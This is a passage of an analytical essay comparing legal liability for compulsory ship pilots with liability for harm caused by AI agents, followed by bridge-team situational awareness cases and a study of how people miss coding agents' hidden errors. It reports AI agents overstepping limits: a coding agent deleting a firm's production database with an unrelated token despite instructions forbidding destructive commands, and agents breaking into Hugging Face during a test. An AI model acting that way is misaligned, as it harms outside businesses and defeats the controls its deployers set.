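The owner also pays for damage to its own ship. In October 1941 the steamship Tower Field, under a compulsory pilot, ran aground on its way into Workington, in north-west England, damaging both the harbour and itself. The owners sued the harbour authority. The Court of Appeal found for them, partly because the authority had failed to give the pilot essential information about the channel, according to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments. On further appeal in 1950, Lord Porter held, in a passage that Woonings quotes, that an owner responsible for a compulsory pilot's faulty navigation is also responsible for the damage to its own ship.

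### Ten million pounds of damage

Suppose a compulsory pilot turns a ship too late and it hits another vessel, doing £10 million of damage. The crew did everything right. The ship is worth £30 million and the pilotage fee was £5,000. The table shows how three sets of rules apply to this accident, with all amounts in pounds. It leaves out the separate rules that let shipowners limit their total liability.

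| Rule | Ship or its owner owes | Pilot owes | Injured party's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old English defence, with a £100 bond | Nothing | Up to £5,100 | £9,994,900 |
| Lien on the ship, as in *The China* | £10 million | Up to £10 million in principle | None |
| Present British law, under the 1987 Act | £10 million | Up to £6,000 | None |

The injured party can't collect the same loss twice, so the second and third rows show the most that each side could have to pay. Under the American rule, the ship's owner could try to recover the £10 million from the pilot afterwards, but would get only what the pilot had. If the ship had been worth £6 million, the lien would have produced at most £6 million. If the pilot had hit a pier in 1901, the shipowner would have owed nothing, and the pier's owner would have had to seek the full loss from the pilot.

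Under the 1987 Act, the shipowner could recover at most £6,000 from the pilot. If the harbour authority employed 40 pilots, its liability would be limited to £40,000, but the owner might not recover even that. In *Compulsory Pilotage*, a University of Cape Town law dissertation, Manjezi (1999) found that British judges had been unwilling to hold these authorities liable to shipowners for their pilots' faults. The owner, or more likely the owner's insurer, would bear at least £9,954,000 of the loss.

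The English reform barely changed what the pilot pays, but it moved the other £9.99 million of the loss from one blameless owner to another.

It also removed a strange all-or-nothing result, in which a minor lapse by the crew could decide who bore almost the entire loss. If a lookout on the piloted ship had been slightly slow to report the other vessel, and this had contributed to the collision, the old defence would have failed and the owner would have owed the full £10 million.

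### Why the loss goes to the ship's side

Holt was right that the shipowner may be as innocent as the person whose property the ship hit. The case for making the owner pay is that somebody has to bear the loss, and the owner is better placed to do it. The owner earns money from the voyage, has an asset in the ship, and can insure against such accidents.

Quick, the pilots' representative, gives the fullest version of the insurance argument in his paper on risk management. Accidents are a regular cost of shipping. Insurance spreads that cost over many voyages, and it ends up as a small part of the price of the goods. In principle pilots could buy the insurance instead, but they would have to recover the premiums from a much smaller income. Suppose cover for pilots' errors costs £500 a voyage. That is 0.1 per cent of the earnings of a ship that makes £500,000 on the voyage, but it would add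 10 per cent to a £5,000 pilotage fee.

The ship also pays the pilotage fee, so it would bear the cost either way. Quick adds that the ship would probably pay twice, because its insurers would be unlikely to cut premiums by as much as pilotage fees rose.

That last argument depends on a guess about how insurers would behave. It is convincing if the pilot is liable as well as the ship, since the ship's insurer must still cover cases where the pilot's policy does not pay. If the law moved all the liability to the pilot, the ship's insurer would have less to cover and its premiums should eventually fall. The comparison of incomes would still favour insuring through the ship, because a small group of pilots would need cover for the largest vessels in the world.

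Scott told the Commons that the old defence of compulsory pilotage made less difference between shipowners than it seemed. An owner who escaped a claim one year might fail to recover the next, when the other ship had the compulsory pilot, and insurance evened out the rest. Cargo owners were different because they were always the ones claiming. Another MP, Major Guest, conceded that dock owners were at a disadvantage too. The new rule helped people who owned no ships the most, because they had got nothing back from the old defence.

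### Whether the limit makes pilots careless

Shipowners have never been entirely happy with this arrangement. After the tanker Sea Empress ran aground in 1996, an accident widely blamed on pilot error, tanker owners campaigned to make pilots legally liable. According to Manjezi, the owners said they knew from their own experience that liability is a strong incentive to take care, and that pilots are largely free of it. They also objected to paying for the mistakes of pilots whose records they could not see and whom they often could not refuse.

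Some countries protect pilots even more than Britain does. When Woonings compared the Australian states in 2010, Victoria limited a pilot's liability to 200 Australian dollars plus the pilotage fee, and Queensland exempted pilots altogether. South African law exempted both pilots and the state company that employed them, though a court there held in 1967 that the company lost its protection if its other employees had contributed to the damage.

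The pilots answered that liability would not make them perform any better and would make pilotage more expensive. Their first claim has some merit, because the threat of a debt too large to pay has a limited effect. A pilot with a house and some savings would lose the same amount from a £1 million judgment as from a £10 million one. If the pilot is insured, the main remaining threat is a higher premium.

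A pilot who errs can still lose their living through discipline. In New York at the time of *Homer Ramsdell*, the commissioners could make a pilot forfeit the fee for mismanaging a ship, and could suspend or revoke the pilot's licence. Under the 1913 Act, British pilotage authorities had similar powers and could also fine pilots, who could appeal to a court, as Hansard records. Today a harbour authority can withdraw a pilot's authorisation. Under the 1987 Act, a pilot who endangers the ship or the people aboard it through neglect of duty can also go to prison for up to two years. That offence does not cover danger to other vessels, so it would not apply to a pilot who sank a barge without endangering the piloted ship.

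So the pilots probably have the stronger argument about their own liability, as long as somebody uses these powers. The protection for their employers is harder to defend. A harbour authority trains its pilots, knows which of them have had accidents and assigns them to ships. It could also afford insurance more easily than a single pilot. If liability makes anyone more careful, it should make the authority more careful.

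Courts have nevertheless been reluctant to let shipowners pass the loss on to a pilot's employer. In the Australian case of *Oceanic Crest* (1986), which Woonings describes, a negligent compulsory pilot damaged a wharf at the port of Dampier, and the shipowner tried to recover the cost from the pilot's employer. The majority rejected the claim. Chief Justice Gibbs reasoned that a pilot at work performs an independent duty imposed by law, and that the power to do so does not come from the employer. A similar argument once protected shipowners, but here it protected a company that had chosen the pilot.

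The tanker owners also demanded that owners be able to check pilots' training and past performance in advance. That would make it harder for an authority to keep sending out a pilot with a bad record, without anyone having to insure the same risk twice.

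## Who pays when an AI agent errs

A ship's owner is usually easy to find, because the ship's name is on its stern and in a public register. But when an AI agent harms an outsider, at least three parties might have to pay: the user who gave it the task, the deployer (who may be the user's employer), and the developer. In the PocketOS deletion, PocketOS was the user and the deployer, and Anthropic and Cursor's maker could both count as developers.

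The party facing liability has so far varied from case to case. Air Canada refused to honour a discount promised by its website chatbot, arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal held the airline, the chatbot's deployer, responsible, as Bruce Schneier recounts in *AI and Liability* (2026). An American court let discrimination claims against Workday, a maker of hiring software, proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted for the employers using it. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the developer could therefore be directly liable too.

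Perplexity makes an assistant that shops on Amazon for its customers, and Amazon sued the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. On 4 August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Yet the customer was not steering the assistant. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on how to navigate the site, according to a passage of the opinion quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI lawsuits. In the terms of pilotage, the court asked who had the command and paid little attention to who had the conduct. The ruling is a weak guide to who pays for damage, because the court was interpreting one word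 of one statute in a dispute over a temporary injunction.

A claimant can choose among four main legal grounds. The claimant could be one of the car-rental firms that opened on the Saturday after the deletion with no record of their bookings.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the rental firm would have to prove that PocketOS owed it a duty of care, that PocketOS took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and that this caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

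There is good evidence that PocketOS was careless. Crane has conceded the mistake with the production key, and the backups shared a volume with the live data. The harm was also foreseeable, since Crane wrote that some subscribers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". PocketOS could reply that it did not know what the token could do and that nobody had yet settled how a careful firm uses an agent. But the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz cautions, in an analysis that PYMNTS summarises, that reasonable care today may look like negligence once industry standards harden.

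The kind of loss is a bigger obstacle, because American and English courts seldom award negligence damages for purely financial loss. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamer's propeller. The US Supreme Court refused to compensate the charterers, who had hired the ship and lost the use of it during the repair. A rental firm that loses the use of PocketOS's database is in a similar position, unless a court treats the booking records as the firm's own property or finds that the two companies had an especially close relationship.

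The firm could also sue the developers. Many scholars think AI is too opaque for the ordinary rules on causation to work. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) calls this view technological exceptionalism. At PocketOS, the chain of events is clear enough from the log to connect the deletion with the stray token. It is unclear why the model produced the deletion request, but that matters only for a claim that Anthropic trained or tested the model carelessly.

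Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 (section 1714.46 of the Civil Code) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". Like section 15 of Britain's Pilotage Act of 1913, it abolishes a defence without creating a new liability. The claimant still needs a legal ground for the claim, such as the state's general duty of ordinary care.

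An analysis for the California Legislature (2025) notes that senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. A deployer therefore cannot defend itself by saying that the agent did it, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. These arguments are similar, and no court seems to have distinguished between them in a reported decision.

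### Treating the agent's act as the deployer's

An employer pays for an employee's wrongs even if it chose and supervised the employee carefully. If courts applied the same rule to AI agents, the rental firm would have to prove that the agent was acting for PocketOS, that the deletion fell within the agent's task, and that the deletion would have been a legal wrong if a person had done it. The firm would not have to prove that PocketOS was careless.

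The agent was plainly working for PocketOS. It is less clear whether the deletion was part of its task, since nobody had asked for it and the written instructions prohibited destructive commands. Employers are often liable for what human employees do on the job, even if they prohibited it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses, but a driver did so anyway and caused a crash. The company had to pay because the driver was doing its work, though in a forbidden way. The PocketOS agent was also in the middle of its assigned job, but it had gone outside the test system with a token unrelated to that job, and an employer is not usually liable for what an employee does entirely outside the job.

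Some claims are hard to apply to AI agents because they depend on state of mind. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *Law of Risky Agents*, describe AI programs as agents that lack intentions, and warn that a rule based on intention might leave the people who use them immune from liability. They would hold those people to objective standards of conduct. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would attribute the agent's conduct to identifiable people, pointing out that courts already infer intent, and sometimes invent it, for companies and humans.

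In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The American hacking statute requires intentional access, and it is hard to say who intended this break-in. The law professor Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do what would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His warning applies less to ordinary accidents, because a negligence claim does not depend on intent.

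On 28 May 2026, a Munich regional court issued the clearest ruling against a company that blamed its users. It held Google directly liable for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, that had wrongly linked two publishers to scams, and it issued an interim injunction. Vetrugno analyses the decision in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected the argument that users were responsible for checking them.

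That makes sense because the injured parties were the publishers, who could not make anybody check. A deployer whose supervisor approved a bad command without reading it is in the same position as Google. The supervisor's lapse may matter inside the company, but it does not relieve the deployer of responsibility to an outsider. The ruling is limited, though, because it concerned a false statement and the court granted an injunction, not damages. Google was both developer and deployer, so the judges did not have to decide which of the two is responsible. Google has said it will appeal, Security Management reported.

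In the United States, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has made a similar argument. On 25 September 2026, he accused companies of describing agents as if they were people to escape liability. He said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports the remark in *A view from DC*, which also reports that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR over recent security incidents.

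Ferguson's comparison covers harm that somebody ordered, but nobody had told the tool at PocketOS to do what it did. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) extends the argument to that case, arguing that responsibility lies with whoever designed the instructions, granted the access and controlled the evidence. That is reasonable, but these may be three different companies. Ferguson's remarks are also not law, and the statute the FTC enforces gives a rental firm no right to sue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the same month that safety depends on making the "creators" liable, which points more clearly to developers.

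### A defective product

Under product liability, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A common American test for defective design, described in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), also requires the claimant to show that the maker could have used a safer design that was practical and affordable.

The rental firm could make a decent case of this kind against Railway. Railway's dashboard for human users already had a confirmation step before deletions, so a safer design existed and cannot have cost much. Railway could hardly call the use unexpected, since it had been promoting AI coding agents to its customers, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The firm might argue that Cursor's maker should have included a block on destructive commands that only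 the user can lift. Anthropic would be the hardest target, because the firm would have to show which change in training would have prevented the request without making the model much less useful. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, and the rule against recovering purely financial losses usually applies here too.

In the European Union, the 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but need not prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the link once the claimant has shown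 that it is likely. The maker also stays liable for defects introduced by its own later updates, and cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

These rules are generous, but they protect only people, not companies. They cover death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, except data used for professional purposes. If the PocketOS deletion had happened in Paris in 2027, the directive would not have helped the rental firms or the customers at their counters, who lost time and perhaps money. The directive suits an agent that controls a heating system or wipes somebody's family photographs much better than one that does office work.

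American lawmakers have proposed going further in two draft bills, neither of which is law. Stanciuc describes one from Representative Lori Trahan that would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and a narrower one from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy about developers who fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

### Contracts

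The rental firm's most promising claim may be for breach of contract. It would have to prove what PocketOS had promised, that PocketOS broke the promise, and how much it lost as a result. The firm could recover financial losses, because contract damages are usually meant to compensate for them.

Contract wording can limit recovery, since software suppliers commonly exclude lost profits and cap what they owe at the fees for a year or less. A rental firm that pays $300 a month under such a cap could recover at most $3,600, however much it lost over the weekend. PocketOS would probably face similar terms in claims against Railway or Cursor's maker, as would Cursor's maker in any claim against Anthropic. Each contract in the chain can stop a company from passing the loss on to its supplier, so the loss tends to stay with or near the people who suffered it first.

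Frankfurt Kurnit says that terms between businesses "do not bind consumers or regulators". A driver who booked a car could therefore claim a refund from the rental firm, whatever the software companies had agreed among themselves. Frankfurt Kurnit adds that courts may look closely at a disclaimer from a party that in practice designed or controlled the AI.

### Making the deployer pay first

As of December 2026, it is fairly well settled that a company cannot escape liability by saying that its AI acted alone. It is still unsettled which company pays, and whether it must pay even if it was careful. No reported decision seems to have dealt with an agent that destroyed an outsider's data unprompted, in a case against both the deployer and the developer.

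Pilotage suggests a rule for such cases. The outsider would claim the whole loss from the deployer, as the owner of a damaged pier claims from the shipowner, without having to work out which company behind the agent was at fault. The deployer would then recover the developer's share from the developer. Schneier supports the first part of this rule, writing that AI agents act for whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them accordingly. Otherwise, he warns, a company could escape liability for mistakes by replacing its staff with AI.

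Deployers lack the excuse that shipowners once had under compulsory pilotage, since nobody forces a particular agent on them. The argument for making deployers pay first assumes that they gain from the agent's work. That is true of a business like PocketOS, which used the agent to save a programmer's time, but less true of a person who lets an assistant buy the groceries. The comparison with shipowners is weaker there, and the company that sells the assistant would be a better choice to pay first.

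Deployers may not be able to insure against an agent's errors. Marine insurers can cover pilots' errors because one pilot's mistake does not make another's more likely. But a fault in a popular model could lead thousands of deployers to file claims in the same week, and insurers are wary of losses that occur together. They also have little claims history on which to base premiums. Insurance might still encourage caution if insurers charged more to cover agents that could delete live data.

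The best reason to make the deployer pay is that it can limit what the agent can do. A deployer can give an agent a password that opens only the test system, whereas a shipowner has no way to stop a pilot from steering into a pier. But the deployer has to be able to find out what a password opens, and Railway had not made that easy for Crane. A deployer in Crane's position should still pay the outsider, but it has a good claim against the vendor.

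A deployer's right to recover losses from an AI developer matters much more than a shipowner's right to recover them from a pilot. A British shipowner can recover almost nothing from the pilot, who could pay little anyway. AI developers have far more money than most deployers, and only they can correct a fault in the model. If deployers cannot recover from them, developers have much less financial reason to fix such faults.

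Suppose an agent's error costs outsiders $500,000, and a defect in the model accounts for 60 per cent of the blame. The table shows how many dollars of the loss each party ends up bearing.

| Situation | Outsiders | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer pays, then recovers the developer's share | 0 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| A contract caps the developer's liability to the deployer at $2,400 | 0 | 497,600 | 2,400 |
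| The same cap applies, and the deployer has only $100,000 | 397,600 | 100,000 | 2,400 |
| The deployer has only $100,000, but outsiders can claim the rest from the developer | 0 | 100,000 | 400,000 |

The third row contains the two most serious objections to the rule. Small deployers cannot pay, and their contracts may prevent them from recovering the money from someone who can. Liability can also push work towards these firms. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers a higher standard of care for agents built for a specific field, and warns that rich developers might then stay out of that field and leave it to poorer companies with less reliable agents.

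Letting outsiders claim the unpaid part from the developer, as in the last row, would deal with both objections. In this example, the developer would pay $100,000 more than its share because of a deployer it may never have heard of. That seems acceptable because the outsiders would otherwise lose the money, and a developer could ask its business customers to carry insurance.

Some people would make the developer pay first because it controls the defect. The think tank interface draws on the law of self-driving cars, where responsibility shifts from drivers towards manufacturers as vehicles become more autonomous, and proposes grading agents by autonomy similarly. But a carmaker knows roughly what its car will do on a road, while the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know that a customer has left a master key in an unrelated file. The outsider also at least knows the deployer's name,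 and paying first does not settle who bears the loss in the end.

Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* objects to designing a rule in advance for who pays. It favors letting judges adapt agency law, the law on acting for others, case by case. The history of ship pilotage gives some reason to doubt that this is enough, because American judges left pier owners worse off than shipowners until Congress intervened.

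### Agents with no owner in sight

A deployer can pay first only if the injured party can find the deployer. A Harvard group has proposed a scheme for when that is difficult, based on how medieval England dealt with dogs and wolves. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches law there, explains the basic idea in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026): someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but someone bitten by a wolf has nobody to sue.

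The scheme sorts agents by how dangerous they are and how firmly they are tied to a responsible party. It classes Air Canada's chatbot as a Pomeranian. According to Farrar (2026) in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, an AI system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first is a pit bull, meaning it is dangerous but owned. Weinstock's example of a fox, which is fairly harmless but has no owner, is an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code. An agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet and answers to nobody is classed as a wolf.

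*Charter of the AI Forest*, by Seán Boddy and colleagues, turns this into rules, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). An owned agent would carry a "digital collar" that identifies its capabilities and its responsible principal, the party it acts for. An agent with no identifiable principal could have its own legal identity, somewhat like a company. To use the open network, it would need assets or insurance to cover the harm it might do. The proposal relies on websites refusing entry to agents with neither a collar nor this financial cover, which would give agents outside the scheme a reason to join it.

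The scheme would class the PocketOS agent as a pit bull, but the rental firm still would not know whom to sue. The scheme assumes that an agent has one owner, and PocketOS, Cursor's maker and Anthropic could each claim that the owner was one of the others. The law would first have to decide which of them the collar should name. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests a rival approach, based on Britain's Animals Act 1971, that treats the user as the animal's "keeper". The keeper pays regardless of fault if the animal belongs to a dangerous species or if the keeper knew that this particular animal was dangerous. The paper acknowledges that a user can hardly know this about an agent that misbehaves rarely and at random. Crane might have escaped liability under the knowledge test, although a deployer who has since read about the PocketOS deletion would find that harder.

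Besides making owners pay for harm afterwards, medieval law could fine them for failing to prevent it. The original 1217 Charter of the Forest continued the practice of cutting three claws from the forefoot of dogs in the royal forests so that they could not chase the king's deer, and an owner who had not done this owed three shillings. The modern equivalent is a fine for giving an agent access it does not need, even if it has done no damage.

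The lien on the ship in *The China* is a closer parallel to the idea of an incorporated agent with its own assets. Requiring an ownerless agent to hold assets or insurance would give claimants something to claim against. But Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that AI agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish. A court could hold the money an agent had deposited, but it could not detain the agent like a ship until somebody paid the rest.

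## What each side knows: situational awareness

Liability rules decide who bears a loss after it happens. Whether anyone could have prevented it depends first on what the people involved knew and what information the agent had at the time.

The usual name for this knowledge is situational awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard definition in 1995. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what is likely to happen next. An officer who sees a flashing light ahead has reached the first level. Recognising it as the buoy that marks a shoal is the second, and working out that the ship will run aground in four minutes is the third. An officer who mistakes one buoy for another can reason perfectly well from there and still put the ship on the rocks. (AI researchers often use the same phrase for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances,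 such as whether somebody is testing it. That is a separate subject.)

A team has a shared mental model when its members understand the plan and the situation in the same way. This does not guarantee awareness, since the whole team can share the same mistake. A team can also have good awareness without everyone knowing the same things. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described navigation on a US Navy ship, where sailors on either side took bearings on landmarks and a colleague used them to plot the ship's position. Neville Stanton and colleagues later developed a theory of distributed situation awareness (2006), in which team members can know different things as long as their knowledge is compatible and reaches whoever needs it.

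### What Canadian pilots and masters reported

The fullest evidence on what masters and pilots tell each other comes from a 1995 study by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, *The operational relationship between ship masters/watchkeeping officers and marine pilots*. The Board began with 273 accidents and lesser incidents that happened in Canadian pilotage waters between February 1981 and May 1992 while a pilot had the conduct of the ship. They included 88 groundings, 43 collisions between moving vessels, and 95 cases in which a ship struck a stationary object such as a quay.

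The Board identified the most significant contributing factor in each occurrence, and in 200 occurrences that factor was human. In 84 of these (42 per cent), the pilot and the master misunderstood each other, the pilot or the officer of the watch was not paying attention, or the pilot and that officer failed to communicate. Another 91 involved misjudgement by the pilot or master.

These categories overlap more than the figures show, because people often misjudge a situation when others have not shared information with them. In May 1991, the pilot of the tanker Irving Nordic thought the ship was further down the St Lawrence than it was and ordered a turn too early. The helmsman was having trouble holding the course but did not mention it, and the officer of the watch was not tracking the position precisely enough to catch the error. Five days later, the bulk carrier Malinska ran aground in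 Lake Ontario after the pilot and the second mate had each calculated the ship's position without comparing results.

The 42 per cent figure also cannot show how much poor communication raises the risk of an accident, because the Board had no matching figures for ships that arrived safely. The crews of those ships may have talked just as little.

The Board sent a questionnaire to 1,300 pilots, masters and ships' officers to find out what normally happened on the bridge. Each of the 20 multiple-choice questions started with "In my experience", so that people would describe what they had seen rather than what the rules required. The Board got 324 replies, from 130 pilots, 142 masters and 52 officers, and then held 34 interviews to help interpret them. The table shows the percentage of each group who answered "always" or, in the last two rows, "always" or "often".

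| Practice | Masters | Officers | Pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot makes sure the officer of the watch understands and acknowledges orders | 50 | 50 | 84 |
| The master or officer tells the pilot how the ship handles | 75 | 71 | 19 |
| The pilot tells the master about local conditions | 26 | 31 | 64 |
| The officer of the watch monitors the ship's movements | 95 | 96 | about 50 |
| The officer of the watch regularly plots the ship's position | about 90 | about 90 | 49 |

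In every row, people rated their own side's practice more highly than the other side did. Yet more than 80 per cent of each group said communication on the bridge was always or often effective. The groups also disagreed about handover briefings, and many officers admitted being somewhat reluctant to question a pilot.

The interviews suggest why people could be satisfied overall but dissatisfied with almost every detail. Masters and pilots each assumed the other already knew what mattered, or would ask. The Board thought the gap over monitoring might have a similar cause, because an officer can plot positions carefully at the back of the bridge without telling the pilot. If so, somebody on the ship knew its position, but the pilot still felt alone and had no reason to expect a warning. Some pilots said plotting positions helped little in the narrowest channels, so a few of the officers they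 had in mind may have had a good reason not to plot them.

These are people's accounts of their own conduct, which are usually flattering. Only a quarter of those who received the questionnaire returned it, few replies came from the west coast, and the 976 people who did not reply may have had different habits. Masters and pilots were also describing different voyages. A master reports on one ship at a time, while a pilot boards many, including some whose masters would never fill in a Canadian questionnaire, so some of the disagreement could remain even if everybody answered truthfully. Sampling error is a smaller problem. With groups of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 11 percentage points on the question about acknowledging orders, and the actual gap was 34.

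The answers are also more than thirty years old. Since then, many ships have gained electronic charts, and voice recorders on the bridge, which let investigators compare what people later say they told each other with what they said at the time.

### Cosco Busan

Early on 7 November 2007, the container ship Cosco Busan left Oakland, California, in dense fog and struck a tower of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. It spilled about 53,500 gallons of fuel oil, which killed more than 2,500 birds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had the bridge recording and the ship's radar images, and the master testified under oath a year later in return for immunity from prosecution. The reconstruction below comes from the NTSB's *Allision of Hong Kong-Registered Containership M/V Cosco Busan with the Delta Tower* (2009). ("Allision" is the legal word for a ship hitting something fixed.)

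The pilot had worked in the bay for 26 years. The master was there for the first time and had joined the ship's management company two weeks earlier. Before departure, the third officer ticked boxes on a form to confirm that the master and pilot had agreed on the passage plan, but the recorder captured no such conversation. The pilot radioed the Coast Guard's traffic service that he would pass between the bridge's Delta and Echo towers, which stand 2,200 feet apart. The master said that the pilot never told him this and that he did not ask.

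| Time | Pilot | Master |
|---|---|---|
| 08:22 | Asks about some red triangles on the electronic chart. They are the symbols for two buoys, one on either side of the Delta tower. | Answers, "This is on bridge." He later testifies that he was guessing and did not think the question was serious. |
| 08:23–08:26 | Turns left, slightly too far north. Decides that the radar picture is distorted and steers by the triangles instead, believing that they mark the middle of the gap. | Watches the radar. He later says he could see the beacon signal that marks the true middle of the gap, but the recorder picks up no comment about it. |
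| 08:27 | Hears from the traffic service that the ship is on a "235 heading". Replies that he is steering 280. The bow is in fact pointing to 262. | Has trouble following the call, because the operator addresses the pilot by his call sign, "Romeo", and does not name the ship. |
| 08:28 | Points to the chart and asks, "This is the center of the bridge, right?" Orders the rudder hard to starboard. | Answers, "Yeah." He later says he meant the centre of the whole bridge. |
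| 08:29 | Sees the tower and orders the rudder hard to port. | Hears the lookout on the bow report the tower in Mandarin, and sees it. |
| 08:30 | The ship hits the tower's protective fender. | |

The pilot's awareness failed at Endsley's second level, comprehension. He saw the triangles but misunderstood them, and steered competently towards the wrong place. The master had a better idea of what the triangles were, but he did not know which gap the pilot was aiming for, so he could not predict that the ship would miss it.

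The traffic operator knew the intended route and could see that the ship was well over 1,000 feet south of it. He gave the pilot a figure of 235, which was the ship's course over ground, the direction in which it was moving. A ship's heading is the direction its bow points, and the two differ when the ship is turning or a current pushes it sideways. The pilot could not reconcile 235 with his own reading and told investigators that it "really stunned" him. The operator and his supervisor then enlarged their displays and realised that the ship would pass dangerously close to the tower. They did not call again, because the pilot sounded calm and they assumed he knew of the danger.

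The master and the traffic service together had most of the information the pilot needed, but the pilot's condition makes the case weaker evidence about teamwork. The NTSB concluded that he was most likely taking several prescription drugs that impair thinking, and that he had trouble interpreting displays he should have found easy. A healthy pilot with his experience would probably have recognised the buoys without help.

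The NTSB investigators nevertheless thought a more active crew would have made the ship less dependent on the pilot's judgement. The crew's best opportunity came at 08:22, when the pilot asked the master, a newcomer, to explain a standard symbol on a chart of the pilot's home waters. The investigators thought this question should have made the master doubt the pilot and follow the ship's progress more closely. They could not determine whether a clear warning from the traffic service in the last few minutes would have prevented the accident.

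### Yangze 7

Nearly seventeen years later, on 19 July 2024, the bulk carrier Yangze 7 ran down the towboat Miss Peggy in the Houston Ship Channel in Texas. It was daylight and visibility was good, but nobody on the ship's bridge had noticed the towboat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Bulk Carrier Yangze 7 and Towing Vessel Miss Peggy* (2026) covers the accident. Both vessels were heading up the channel, with the larger and faster Yangze 7 behind.

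At 13:58 the towboat was 2,240 feet ahead of the Yangze 7, moving at 6.4 knots while the Yangze 7 moved at 9.9. The gap was closing at about 350 feet a minute, so anyone who had looked at both vessels could have predicted a collision in a little over six minutes, and they collided after about five and a half.

The pilot had been on the phone to another pilot for 39 minutes, on matters unrelated to the voyage, and hung up less than two minutes before the collision. The second officer, who was the officer of the watch, was concentrating on the Silvio, a gas tanker coming the other way, and so was the bosun, a senior seaman posted on the bow. The bosun noticed the towboat less than a minute before the impact and reported it as 20 to 30 metres away, when it was 164. At about the same time, the pilot asked whether the engine was at half ahead. The second officer said yes, then corrected himself,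 because it was at full ahead.

Outside help was no better. The traffic service did not mention the Miss Peggy when it read out the vessels in the area. The towboat's captain had not looked astern, and first noticed the Yangze 7 as it went past him in the water. The only clear warning came from the mate of a passing tug, seven seconds before the collision. The Miss Peggy capsized and one of its five crew died.

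The NTSB gave the probable cause as a loss of situation awareness by the pilot, the bridge team and the towboat's captain, due to their failure to keep a proper lookout. As far as the record shows, the people on the Yangze 7's bridge all expected to pass the Silvio and then round the next bend. Their shared mental model left out the towboat. Discussing the plan more thoroughly would not have corrected it, because they had to look outside to learn about the towboat. On the Cosco Busan, by contrast, other people already had the missing facts, so better communication might have been enough.

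### How often supervisors catch an agent's errors

Recent experiments have found that supervisors checking an agent's work sometimes overlook an error, as the crew of the Yangze 7 overlooked the towboat, and sometimes see the evidence but misread it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people build small pieces of software in Python with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, one piece of the agent's code was correct, one had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and one had an error that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

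In the first round, the participants found and fixed 10 of the 36 hidden errors. After seeing how their finished programs had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second round. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. A supervisor's belief that they checked properly is therefore poor evidence that the work is sound.

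The time participants spent was a better guide to whether they fixed the hidden error. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Skill in Python also helped: beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent. Experience of using agents made no measurable difference.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden error came straight after a task with failed checks, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, each success by an agent that is usually right would make its supervisor less ready for the next error.

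The participants were mostly young, moderately skilled programmers working on unfamiliar exercises with nothing at stake. Professionals checking their own company's code might do better, but they would also have far more of it to read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with 17 developers, whose oversight consisted of spot checks and rules of thumb, with little full review.

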